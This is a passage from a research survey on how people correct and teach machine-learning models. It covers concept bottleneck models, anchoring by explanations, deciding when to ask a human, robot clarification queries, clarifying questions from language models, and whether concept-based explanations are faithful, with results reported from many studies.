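All of these comparisons use 13 people per group and one-sided statistical tests, and several results are close to the usual threshold for significance. Bogani and colleagues add that a slider is an odd control for a true-or-false concept, such as whether the dealer's card is worth ten, and may have confused people.

For systems that learn, it matters more that edits often left the models' answers no better or even worse, although they usually made the concept values more accurate. Only 14 of the clinicians' 93 edits changed the diagnosis. Furby and colleagues suggest that the models gave weight to different concepts from the ones people cared about, which would mean that people competently corrected concepts that had little effect on the answer.

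Many edits weren't corrections. Furby and colleagues counted an edit as a correction if the person moved a concept once, to a value close to "present" or "absent". By that standard, 45 of the clinicians' 93 edits and 160 of the players' 243 were exploratory, made to see how the answer would change or without much certainty about the concept. Players later reset 60 of their edits to roughly the original values. Exploring is a good way to build a mental model, but a system that saved every edit as a training label would be learning from people's experiments. A separate button for "this concept is wrong" would at least let developers distinguish corrections from exploration.

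### When people see the machine's answer first

In both sets of experiments, people saw the model's answer before finalising their own. This risks *anchoring*, in which a person's judgement shifts towards an answer they have already seen. Anchoring may help a user who wants to classify one sparrow, if the model is usually right. It is more harmful in training, because the person's answers are supposed to provide information the model lacks.

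In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) tested this with a model that selected cases for people to label as it learned. They analysed data from 36 participants, 12 in each of three groups, who judged from census data whether a person earned more than 80,000 dollars a year. One group only gave labels. Another saw the model's prediction and confirmed or rejected it. The third also saw a bar chart of the five features that most influenced the prediction. Everyone first practised on 20 cases with the answers revealed, then taught two versions of the model, an early one trained on two labelled examples and a late one trained on about 200.

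| Version and display | Person agreed with model | Person was right |
|---|---|---|
| Early, labels only | 55.0% | 66.7% |
| Early, prediction | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| Early, prediction and explanation | 62.9% | 63.3% |
| Late, labels only | 47.9% | 54.2% |
| Late, prediction | 55.8% | 58.8% |
| Late, prediction and explanation | 60.0% | 55.0% |

Participants agreed with the model more often with each addition to the display, by 8 points overall with the early model and 12 with the late one, but their accuracy didn't rise accordingly. Compared with seeing the prediction alone, seeing an explanation as well helped people who had done well during practice to give better labels, but led those who had done badly to give worse ones. The weaker group became more likely to agree with the model when it was wrong. Ghai and colleagues had instead expected explanations to help most where knowledge was lacking.

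This may be because a person needs some knowledge of the subject to find fault with an explanation. To someone without that knowledge, a neat bar chart may just make the prediction look well founded.

Active learning makes the problem worse because it selects uncertain cases, where the model's predictions are hardly better than guesses. These cases are also hard for people, and participants were less accurate with the late model, whose questions were harder.

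The damage didn't extend to the model's accuracy, at least over 20 questions. The early model ended up 64 to 67 per cent accurate and the late one 80 to 81 per cent, with no reliable difference between groups. With only 12 people per group, though, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

Explanations also took more mental effort. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the effort of working with the early model at 3.00 with explanations and 2.08 with labels alone. For the late model, the ratings were 3.14 and 2.25. Only people who already knew something about AI reliably reported the extra effort, perhaps because they examined the charts more closely. But people who saw explanations could better judge how much the model had improved. Their willingness to rely on it rose from 2.42 for the early version to 2.99 for the late one. This rise matches the model's real improvement, and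 the other groups didn't show it. Being able to judge the model's progress could help a teacher decide when to stop training it.

People rated explanations of correct predictions higher than explanations of wrong ones, so a low rating could be a sign that a label is wrong. Of their 258 written comments, 45 per cent contained nothing a model could learn from. In the most common useful kind, with 81 examples, people asked for a feature to count for more or less. They usually mentioned one feature at a time and almost never said how much to change it.

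Ghai and colleagues suggest that people could give their own judgement before seeing the explanation, or see only part of it, without the prediction. Concept bottleneck models suit the second idea. An interface could show the six bird concepts, ask the person to check them, and reveal the predicted species only afterwards. The person would then have no answer to defend or defer to while looking for stripes, although the displayed concepts could still act as anchors. Asking "Does this bird have a striped chest?" without showing the encoder's value would avoid that anchoring too, but the person would have to answer questions about many concepts that were already right.

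### Asking only when the person is likely to be right

Another response is to accept that people make mistakes and build this into the model. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a model to decide for each concept whether to predict it or ask a person. The designer sets a cost λ for each question. An error costs 1, whoever makes it. The expected costs for one concept are therefore

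predicting: the probability that the model is wrong

asking: λ + the probability that the person is wrong

Suppose λ, the penalty for consulting a person, is 0.1 and the model has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong about whether a bird's bill is cone-shaped. If the person is wrong about such pictures 20 per cent of the time, consulting them has an expected loss of 0.3, compared with 0.4 for using the model's prediction, so consulting them is better. If the person is wrong 35 per cent of the time, the expected loss of consulting them rises to 0.45 and the model's prediction is better. These probabilities aren't known in advance, so the model learns when to consult the person from past cases that record both the true value and the person's answer.

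In one example, the model was classifying a photograph of a sparrow and selected 5 of its 112 concepts to be checked. These were hard to judge because grass partly covered the bird's underparts and its back was barely visible. The answers corrected the model's prediction of the species. Perfect answers about all 112 concepts would have led to the same prediction, only with higher confidence.

The results were less encouraging over the whole bird collection. Pugnana and colleagues simulated a person whose concept answers were as uncertain as those of the original annotators. Once asking a question carried more than a small penalty, a model that could ask about concepts was no more accurate than one that could only hand over the final decision. They conclude that asking has no advantage when people are unreliable about the concepts. In that case, the method helps by not asking them.

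The model can also handle gaps in the concept list. The researchers tested it on small pictures of animals and vehicles, using concepts that could not distinguish a deer from a cat. Correcting those concepts would not help, but the model could ask a person for the final answer instead. When there was no penalty for asking, the model and the person together were 98 per cent accurate, and the model still answered 82 per cent of the time by itself. When the penalty for asking was half the penalty for an error, the model rarely asked, and accuracy fell to 83 per cent.

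The concept-based system in *DeCoDe* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2025) can answer alone or leave the case to the person, and it adds a third option of combining their judgements.

A simpler rule is to ask about the concepts the encoder predicts with the least confidence. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) recommends this for models trained on faulty concept labels, because even a moderate number of wrong labels weakens both the predictions and the effect of later corrections. The rule needs no record of the person's past answers, but it also doesn't account for their quality. In Skirzyński and colleagues' robot test, it would probably have sent the question about knees to a language model that could only guess.

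Learning when to ask a particular person is difficult in practice because someone has to collect enough of that person's answers to estimate where they go wrong. Pugnana and colleagues simulated most of the people in their study, and their method assumes a single expert whose habits don't change. It also treats every question as equally demanding, although they expect that saying whether a bird has a cone-shaped bill is easier than naming its species.

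## Which questions can people answer well?

A question is useful only if the person can answer it, and people often do worst on the questions that would teach a machine the most. Active learning favours cases the machine is uncertain about, which tend to lie near the border between two categories, where people are often unsure too.

Suppose a model assigns equal probability to two labels. A label from someone who is always right provides 1 bit of information, but if the person is right only 55 per cent of the time, it provides less than 0.01 bits. A label for a case where the model assigns 90 per cent probability to one option would be more informative if the person is always right on such cases, providing 0.47 bits on average.

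### Characters that nobody could read

In 1992, Eric Baum and Kevin Lang tried to train a neural network to recognise handwritten digits by letting it generate pictures for people to label. According to *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997), the attempt failed because people's answers were too inconsistent. A typical picture was a blur midway between a 5 and a 7. Many of the pictures contained no recognisable symbol, according to *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009).

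*Textual Membership Queries* (Zarecki and Markovitch, 2018) traces the failure to a mismatch between what a learner can encode and what a person can judge. A 100-by-100-pixel black-and-white picture can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms, and hardly any look like a digit. Text has the same problem. A classifier that only counts words encodes "man bites dog" and "dog bites man" identically. It can also encode "man", "dog" and "cat" appearing once each, which don't make a sentence anyone could label.

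The usual remedy is to choose from real examples, either by searching a large collection for the most useful one or by deciding whether to ask about each example as it arrives. People can at least read the messages in an inbox, because other people wrote them. Questions limited to real examples can still be useful. In a test that Settles reports, a classifier separating messages about baseball from messages about hockey reached 81 per cent accuracy when it selected the 30 messages to be labelled, against 73 per cent when they were selected at random.

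A readable example can still be hard to judge, as the later questions in Ghai and colleagues' study were. Angluin and colleagues studied learners that accept "I don't know" as an answer. In one version, the finished classifier may give the examples that received this answer either label, because if nobody can tell whether a blurred digit is a 5 or a 7, it doesn't matter which label it gets. This reasoning is weaker for moles, because a mole is either malignant or not, even when the doctor can't tell.

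Finding enough real examples to choose from is also difficult when one category is rare. Zarecki and Markovitch therefore generate new sentences from a few labelled ones by replacing nouns, verbs and adjectives with related words that fit the grammar. They tested this with a trained model in place of the person. Schumann and Rehbein (2019) found in *Active Learning via Membership Query Synthesis for Semi-Supervised Sentence Classification* that generated sentences could be competitive with ones chosen from a collection and took substantially less time to label.

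Invented questions don't cause this problem when no person has to answer them. Settles describes a laboratory robot that designed its own experiments on yeast and got each answer by checking whether the yeast grew. The materials for its experiments cost a hundredth as much as those for randomly generated ones.

### Labels, demonstrations and features

A robot can also ask for something other than a label. Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, compared three kinds of query:

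- In a *label query*, the robot performs a movement and asks whether it was correct.
- In a *demonstration query*, the robot sets up a situation, such as a starting position for its arm, and asks the person to show it what to do from there.
- In a *feature query*, the robot asks about one aspect of the task in general, such as whether the angle of a bottle matters.

In a first study of what people ask when they are the learners, twelve participants watched two videos of each of four simple tasks, such as stacking coloured circles, and could ask the experimenter anything except what the task was for. They averaged about 41 questions each, of which 82 per cent were feature queries, 14 per cent label queries and 4 per cent demonstration queries. Most questions (81 per cent) called for a yes or no. Participants rarely asked open-ended questions about what value a feature could have, and preferred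 to ask whether the feature mattered, whether it had to have a certain value, or whether it could have another one.

In 62 per cent of their questions, they also used their hands to do something with the objects, such as grip a block in several ways while asking whether the grip mattered. A robot can do the same when a feature has no everyday name. For example, it can tilt a bottle and ask whether to keep it like that, without mentioning the rotation of its gripper about the x-axis.

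In the second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, add salt and pour a soft drink. Simon asked two scripted questions about each skill, using a different kind of query for each skill.

| Query | Ranked smartest | Ranked easiest | Time to ask | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 3 people | 10 people | 14.1 s | 3.3 s |
| Demonstration | 2 people | 3 people | 7.4 s | 24.1 s |
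| Feature | 13 people | 5 people | 9.6 s | 7.2 s |

The ranking for smartness was statistically significant, but the ranking for ease was not. The average answer time for feature queries falls to 4.1 seconds without the few people who didn't understand the question until the experimenter repeated it. Label and feature queries took about equally long when asking time is included, because Simon had to perform a whole movement before asking for a label.

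Quick answers sometimes left out useful information. One participant said yes to a way of pouring cereal but later explained in the questionnaire that it would work only with a full box. Another couldn't answer a question about pouring heights with yes or no because "it depended". Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that robots should learn to handle answers such as "sometimes". A robot also can't tell from a "no" to a whole movement which part was wrong, so they propose asking after each step.

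"Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions" recommends using mainly feature queries, though it notes that these are the hardest for a robot to generate in a form people understand. The recommendation is based on what people ask and which questions they think are smart, not on how much a robot learns. Simon, the robot in the study, didn't train on the answers, and participants disagreed about which questions were most informative. Each kind of query was also tied to one skill, so participants may have been reacting partly to the skill.

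### Which feature should the robot ask about?

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) introduces Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), a method for finding features worth asking about. ASQ looks for features that people seem to have neglected while demonstrating a task. A robot using ASQ already encodes the relevant feature but is uncertain how much the person cares about it, unlike the robot that detects it can't explain a person's push.

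Suppose someone guides a robot's arm three times to show it how to carry coffee. They keep the mug level each time, but pass the laptop at 10, 30 and 50 centimetres. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on the mug. ASQ represents these two possibilities with separate numbers for each feature i:

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

Here τ is a movement, φᵢ(τ) is the feature's total value along it, θᵢ is how much the person cares about the feature, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. If βθ is 2 for laptop distance, a movement that scores one unit higher on distance is 7.4 times as likely as an otherwise identical one. If βθ is 0, the two are equally likely. The product is 0 both for someone who doesn't care about the laptop and for someone who cares but isn't paying attention, so the demonstrations can't distinguish them.

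ASQ tries to resolve this in five steps:

1. A language model removes features that are unlikely to matter for the task, such as the distance to a fork.
2. The robot calculates how much each remaining feature varies across the demonstrations. If the mug's tilt was 2, 3 and 4 degrees, its variance is 1, while the variance of the laptop distance is 400.
3. Since centimetres and degrees aren't comparable, the robot compares each variance with those from simulated demonstrators who did or didn't attend to that feature. It then picks the most probable set of neglected features.
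4. The robot names those features, says it is uncertain how to handle them, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them.
5. The training procedure fits one set of θ values to all the demonstrations. For the first set, it assumes low attention to the named features and high attention to the others. For the new set, it assumes the reverse.

As an example of the third step, suppose a laptop variance of 400 is nine times as likely from someone who neglects the laptop, and a tilt variance of 1 is four times as likely from someone who attends to tilt. If all four combinations were equally likely beforehand, the chance is 72 per cent that the person neglected only the laptop, 18 per cent that they neglected both, 8 per cent that they neglected neither and 2 per cent that they neglected only tilt, so the robot would ask about the laptop.

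### What naming the feature achieved

Merker and colleagues tested the last two steps on 12 people, who taught a real robot arm to carry a mug. Everyone heard the four goals in advance: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from electronics and people. The robot's starting data neglected either the person or the laptop. Each participant gave new demonstrations after three kinds of request. In one, the robot named the neglected feature, in another it gave no guidance, and in the third it first performed the movement it currently rated best.

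The researchers then measured how well the movements favoured by the retrained robot met the true goals, as a share of the range between the best and worst available:

| Before asking for demonstrations | Change in reward | Workload (0–100) | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot named the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 people |
| Robot gave no guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 people |
| Robot showed its movement | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 people |

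Only the demonstrations that followed a named feature improved the robot on average, by just 2 per cent or so of the range. The named feature was always the right one, so the study doesn't show what happens when the robot names the wrong feature. Differences in workload and preference were not significant. Some people liked seeing the robot's movement because it gave them something concrete to repair.

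The improvement also depended heavily on the weighting in the fifth step. Without it, the demonstrations that followed a named feature changed the reward by −0.017, about the same as the other two kinds. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three kinds, the differences were no longer significant, although naming the feature still gave the best result. So the study gives only weak evidence that people demonstrated the task better once they knew what the robot was unsure of.

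Naming the feature is still useful because it supports the training procedure's assumption that the person attended to that feature. Nearly everyone said they had emphasised the feature the robot named. After watching the robot's movement, people often misidentified the problem, so the assumption would have been much riskier.

People also interpreted the request differently. When the robot said it was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some participants showed it a safe working distance, and others moved the mug as far away as they could. The average distance barely changed, but the spread between people more than doubled. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the behaviour in question, much as Cakmak and Thomaz's participants held up an object while asking about it.

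Since everyone in the study knew all four goals, it can't show whether ASQ distinguishes features people neglect from features they don't care about. The method mostly relies on the language model to remove the latter. Merker and colleagues propose that the robot first ask whether a feature matters and request demonstrations only if it does. Based on the earlier times, answering might take about 4 seconds, while each demonstration in this study took about 16.

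### Comparisons on the right subject

A robot can also learn about a neglected feature without another demonstration. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a follow-up in which the robot shows two movements and asks which is better. The robot keeps what it learned from the first demonstrations about well-covered features, discards what it inferred about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have almost no weight. The neglected features are then the main source of uncertainty, so when the robot chooses the most informative comparison, as is usual, it selects movements that differ in those features.

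After five comparisons in simulation, robots that corrected their starting beliefs this way did 13 per cent better than robots using the standard method. But if a robot wrongly treated a well-covered feature as neglected, it discarded a correct lesson and had to relearn it.

Twelve people then answered ten comparisons for each of two tasks under four conditions, with or without the corrected beliefs and with or without a sentence naming the neglected feature. Each change improved what the robot learned, and combining them helped more than the sum of their separate effects. The sentence also made the questions easier to answer and lowered the workload. As before, the researchers supplied the correct diagnosis.

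When an explanation directs someone's attention to one feature, the robot learns little from their answers about how to balance that feature against the others. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature. In simulations with a single neglected feature, explanations helped over the first few questions, but performance later declined. Merker and colleagues suggest drawing the person's attention to more features as the robot resolves its uncertainty, though they haven't tested when to do this.

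In the ASQ study, comparisons were far less physically demanding than guiding the arm (3.8 against 31.7 out of 100), but overall workload didn't differ reliably. Making many comparisons can still be tiring. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), which concerns assistive robots for people with paralysis, reports that people found it much less burdensome to describe what they wanted in their own words than to compare every pair of settings. The researchers had to stop the comparisons after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue.

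### When the machine asks about the wrong things

Even when people answer all of a machine's questions correctly, its worst mistakes can go undetected. *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* (Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, 2020) shows how this can happen in methods like CAIPI, where the machine chooses an example and explains its prediction.

Their example is a map with 100 red points in 25 small clusters and 941 blue points everywhere else. A classifier that has seen red points from only a few clusters confidently predicts that the rest of the map is blue. It selects uncertain points for labeling, so it keeps selecting points at the edges of the clusters it has already found. It soon classifies those points correctly and for good reasons, and the person watching concludes that it has learned the task. If it has found only five clusters of four points each,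 it misses 80 of the 100 red points.

Popordanoska and colleagues call this *narrative bias*, because the series of explained examples makes the classifier look better than it is. Every explanation may be accurate, but the classifier's uncertainty determines which examples the person sees, which leaves out the mistakes it makes with confidence. Overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem clearly either, since a classifier that misses 80 red points and gets everything else right still scores 92 per cent.

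Their remedy, *explanatory guided learning*, lets the person choose the examples. The machine first summarises its behaviour over the whole map, for instance by dividing the map into ten regions and showing a typical point and the predicted colour for each. The person looks for a region where the summary is wrong and supplies a counterexample from it. The machine then retrains and updates the summary, and the person looks for another error. On the red and blue points, this method found the missing clusters and learned much faster than active learning or random choice.

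The people in this test were simulated. The best always chose the region with the most errors. Others chose less reliably, picking region i with probability proportional to exp(θmᵢ), where mᵢ is the region's number of errors and θ is the person's skill. With θ at 0.1, a person choosing between a region with ten errors and one with none would pick the first 73 per cent of the time. The method worked well even at that level of skill. But the simulated people had an easy job, because after choosing a region they always picked a point that the classifier had got wrong. A real person could do that only by knowing both the true colour and the prediction.

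Finding a counterexample is therefore much harder than labelling a point. The person must understand the summary, which may be too rough to show a small cluster, and know of a case that contradicts it. The map teachers in Göpfert and colleagues' study could choose useful points without explanations, but they could see the correct map. Popordanoska and colleagues suggest alternating between the two approaches, with the machine asking most of the questions and showing a summary when new answers stop changing the model.

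### Clarifying questions from language models

Language models can generate questions about preferences in ordinary sentences, so the questions don't have to come from a fixed list of features. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) introduced *generative active task elicitation*, in which a model infers what someone wants through open-ended questions. The method is meant for people who have only a vague idea of their preferences and would leave things out if they wrote instructions on their own.

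Later researchers have tried to make the questions better or easier to answer. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes a small model trained to ask about preferences, but another model gave the answers. One prompt in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) instructs a model to ask one short question at a time and offer a few levels to choose from, such as brief, moderate or detailed. These questions resemble the closed questions that Cakmak and Thomaz recommended, and they could likewise miss answers like "it depends".

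Every question also delays the answer the user wants. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) treats this as a trade-off between asking fewer questions and fitting the result more closely to the user's preferences. Suppose a user either wants prices in a travel plan or doesn't. If the model's guess would be right half the time, asking raises the chance of a match by 50 percentage points. If the guess would be right 90 per cent of the time, asking adds only 10 points, which may not be worth the delay. This calculation assumes that users know their preferences and report them correctly.

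Asking questions also uses up people's patience. In *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026), 50 people judged possible replies to users' messages, and most often preferred a direct answer over a question. They were more receptive to questions when the user wanted advice or was doing creative work. But they were judging other people's conversations, and might have valued a question more if the answer had affected them. In the preregistered study in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), participants describe a picture to an assistant and can stop answering its questions whenever they like, so the task accounts for impatience.

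The clearest evidence of how clarifying questions affect people comes from Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. Half received an answer immediately, and the other half first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person saw one correct answer and two that broke a stated requirement. For example, someone who needed a smart lock within a week might say they wanted to install it themselves, and then receive a plan for doing so in two weeks.

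| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time reading the answer | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
| Accepted correct answers unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted wrong answers unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they checked the answers they received less and accepted them more. Some of the extra acceptance was justified because the answers were tailored to their preferences, but tailoring doesn't justify accepting a plan that misses a deadline.

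The questions also affected which errors people missed. Among those who had answered questions, 60 per cent accepted a wrong answer when the error concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 43 per cent when it concerned another topic. They described the error in 23 per cent of cases when the assistant had asked about the topic and 37 per cent when it had not. Seeing their own choice reflected in a paragraph may have reassured them that the rest of it was right.

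The assistant used prepared questions and answers, and participants worked on decisions they hadn't chosen. People spending their own money might check more carefully. But if the effect holds in ordinary use, it would also distort training on users' reactions. Zheng and colleagues found that people wrote fewer follow-up requests after answering questions, and a system like Cursor's, which learns partly from dissatisfied follow-ups, could wrongly treat the drop in follow-ups as a sign of better work.

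## Does an explanation in human terms still describe the machine?

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "Savannah sparrow" and gives a striped chest as its reason. Anyone who sees the photograph can object if the chest is plain. But if the classifier actually relied on the grass behind the bird, that objection won't fix the classifier. Such mismatches could be common, because making an explanation readable usually means simplifying or leaving out part of what the model computed.

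A *faithful explanation* correctly describes what produced the model's output. The explanation about the striped chest could fail in three ways:

- It is false if the classifier used only the grass. Correcting the stripes then has no effect on how the classifier decides.
- It is incomplete if the classifier used both the stripes and the grass. The correction works, but the grass keeps its influence.
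- Its words mislead if the classifier has an internal value named "striped chest" that also rises when there is grass in the picture. The correction then changes more than the person intended.

### Recomputing the answer from the explanation

An ordinary concept bottleneck model computes its answer from the concept values it displays, which rules out the most obvious kind of false explanation. Methods that look for concepts inside an already trained network lack this safeguard. Kumar and Ahuja (2026) tested seven of them in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*. Each method finds patterns in the network's internal values, presents them as concepts, and scores each one's importance to each possible answer.

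The test is whether the explanation alone can reproduce the network's output. For each possible answer, Kumar and Ahuja multiply every concept's value c by its importance α and add up the results:

score = α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + … + αₖcₖ

They convert the scores into probabilities and take half the sum of the differences from the network's own probabilities. If the network gives "cat" 90 per cent and "dog" 10 per cent, while the explanation yields 60 and 40, the distance is (0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.3. A perfect explanation scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. On a network that recognises everyday objects, with five concepts per answer, the methods scored as follows:

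| Method | Same top answer as the network | Distance from its probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.93 |
| C-SHAP | 6.3% | 0.88 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.88 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.63 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.43 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.38 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.20 |

Five of the seven usually led to the network's top answer, but none closely matched its full set of probabilities. Someone who asks why the network chose a beetle rather than a fly also needs to know what probability it gave the fly. An older test had missed some of these problems. It gave a perfect score even when Kumar and Ahuja replaced the importance scores with random numbers, because it never used those scores.

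Their own test is strict, since an explanation might describe a network well even if simple addition doesn't reproduce the network's output. They reply that the addition represents what a reader must do mentally, and that a more complicated calculation wouldn't help the reader understand. But most of the methods find the concepts for each answer using only pictures of that answer, so the test also applies those concepts to pictures they weren't meant for. For someone who only wants to know why the network chose its top answer, the explanations may be more useful than the distances suggest.

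Longer explanations didn't reliably help. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily as the number of concepts grew, and their gains levelled off.

### When a machine's concept matches a person's

Even if an answer does come from the displayed values, those values may not mean what their names suggest, as with the "sentiment neuron" that Hewitt and colleagues discuss. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) sets out when a person can safely name a machine's value after one of their own concepts.

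They imagine a person with a set of knobs, each of which controls one property of a scene, such as an object's colour or size. The person turns one knob at a time and watches the machine's internal values. If one value responds to the size knob and to nothing else, the person can call it "size". In the simplest case, where the properties can vary independently, a match requires two things:

1. Each machine value depends on only one human concept. As long as that concept stays the same, changing the others has no effect on the value.
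2. The value changes in a way the person can anticipate. On average, it always rises or always falls as the concept increases.

Each machine value m has to take the form m = μ(g, n), where g is a single human concept, n is random noise, and μ moves in only one direction as g increases. A value of 3 for small objects, 1 for medium ones and 2 for large ones would meet the first condition because it depends only on size. It would fail the second because it falls and then rises as size increases, so a person turning the size knob would struggle to make sense of it.

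The conditions allow the machine some freedom, such as storing temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, because a person can trace both values to the same concept. When one property affects another, as heating a piece of metal changes its colour, the machine's values for them should change together in the same way. The match also always depends on the particular person, since "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to the patient.

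*Concept leakage* occurs when a concept value carries information that doesn't belong to the concept. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a model learns the shape and size of white figures on a black background. The model is then frozen, and a second model uses its shape and size values to predict whether a figure is nearer the top right or the bottom left corner. Shape and size are unrelated to position, so if the second model does better than chance, information about position has leaked into the values. Marconato and colleagues measure leakage by how much the concept values improve the best possible predictor, and they prove that values which match human concepts don't leak.

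### How a true correction can misfire

A small example shows why leakage matters to someone making corrections. Suppose a model must distinguish two equally common bird species. Both have striped chests, but one has a long tail and the other a short one. The only concept on the model's list is "striped chest", which should be 1 for every bird.

During training, the encoder learns to output 0.9 for long-tailed birds and 0.6 for short-tailed ones. Both values are above 0.5, so they count as "present", and the model scores 100 per cent on concept accuracy. The predictor, however, makes use of the difference. It computes a total of 20 × (value − 0.75) and converts it into the probability of the long-tailed species:

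| Bird | "Striped chest" | Total | Probability of long-tailed species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-tailed | 0.9 | 3 | 95% |
| Short-tailed | 0.6 | −3 | 5% |
| Short-tailed, after a person confirms the stripes | 1.0 | 5 | 99% |

The model identifies both species correctly until a person corrects one of its concept values. The person sees a value of 0.6 for a bird whose chest is plainly striped, and sets it to 1. The correction is true, but it erases the information about the tail, and the model then misidentifies the bird. This kind of leakage could explain why correcting every concept cut accuracy so sharply in Skirzyński and colleagues' robot test.

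Skirzyński and colleagues also measured leakage directly, as how much more information a predicted concept carries about the answer than the concept's true value does. In the bird example, the true value carries none because every bird has stripes, while the predicted value carries 1 bit, which is enough to identify the species. On the robots, leakage was 0.05 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.11 for the leakiest variant. A variant called ECBM scored almost zero, but only because it predicts the answer from the picture instead of from its concepts, so an explanation based on those concepts would have been false.

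*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports another test, which scrambles the concept information so that the names no longer fit the pictures. A model that relies on what its concepts mean should then do no better than chance. One widely used kind of model, which gets its concept labels from software instead of people, still did well above chance because its concepts leaked information unrelated to their names.

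### The case for letting concepts leak

One remedy for leakage is to round every concept value to 0 or 1 before passing it to the predictor. In the bird example, this would make the model useless, because every bird would get a 1 and the model could only guess the species.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that in most real tasks nobody can list every concept that matters in advance, so a model without leakage is limited to the concepts on the list. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes allowing *benign leakage*, in which the model's other values must retain the information that the named concepts leave out, and the information about each named concept must stay in the part that a correction changes.

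For the two birds, this would mean storing the tail in a separate, unnamed value, so that confirming the stripes would not change the information about the tail. To encourage this, training adds a penalty for wrong answers the model gives once all the named concepts are set to their true values.

Espinosa Zarlenga tested a model with 22 named bird concepts and 500 unnamed values. It identified the species 73 per cent of the time, against 48 per cent for a model restricted to the 22 concepts, and both predicted the concepts about equally well. The larger model also improved when a program corrected its concept predictions. Without the penalty, some leaky models hardly responded to corrections.

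The two models also seemed to use the concepts in similar ways. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five values with the largest weights in each model for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, compared with 4.5 for two training runs of the restricted model. But this comparison covers only the largest weights, and 500 small ones can have a large combined effect. The extra 25 points of accuracy must have come largely from the unnamed values, which an explanation in terms of the 22 concepts leaves out.

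Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either if its concept list is incomplete. This conflates two kinds of completeness. If the restricted model uses only the 22 concepts, they fully describe how it reached its answer, even though they don't fully describe the birds. Someone checking whether a loan model relies on gender needs a complete description of how the model reached its answer. Someone who mainly wants the right species may reasonably prefer the more accurate model, even with a partial explanation.

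Corrections can do harm even when the information is kept separate. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove that a model can satisfy one of the two conditions exactly and come as close as you like to the other, yet get worse when someone corrects a concept. This can happen when the predictor has learned to compensate for the encoder's mistakes. Suppose the encoder regularly misses stripes on birds in long grass, and the predictor has learned that "no stripes" together with an unnamed value usually means a Savannah sparrow. A person who adds the missing stripes creates a combination the predictor has never seen, so its answer may get worse.

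Verghese and colleagues trained bird models with Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty and had a program correct 50 concepts one at a time, in 512 different orders. Correcting all 50 helped on average, but in 91 per cent of the orders the model's average error at some point rose above its level before any correction. This matters because few people would check all 50. Adding a penalty for any single correction that raises the error cut this share to 51 per cent and left accuracy at about 78 per cent. Even without that added penalty, the increases were small, averaging 0.005 at the worst point in each order, although a small average could hide large changes for individual birds. The problem was worse when the concept list left out more of what mattered.

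### A definition based on symmetries

These disputes are hard to settle partly because researchers disagree about what makes a model interpretable. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, propose a definition that someone could test. A *symmetry* here is a change that leaves something important the same, such as translating a model's terms into a person's without altering the prediction. They suggest that an interpretable model needs four:

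1. *Inference equivariance* means that the person can predict the model's output. Translating the input into the person's terms and letting them predict gives the same result as running the model and translating its output.
2. *Information invariance* means that the model can compress its input without losing anything relevant to the answer. Otherwise, nobody could check the first symmetry. Even a 10-by-10 black-and-white picture has 2¹⁰⁰ possible forms.
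3. *Concept-closure invariance* means that translated words still apply to the same things. Translating "black" as "noir" passes, because both words pick out the same objects, but translating it as "un" doesn't.
4. *Structural invariance* means that the model combines its concepts in a way the person can follow. A student who can only add up weighted reasons can't simulate a rule such as "exactly one of these two, but not both".

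The definition excludes several popular methods. Feature attributions fail the second symmetry because they stay at the level of the raw input. A decision tree that works on individual pixels fails the third. Sparse autoencoders fail the fourth, as does a concept model that feeds its concepts into an unrestricted neural network.

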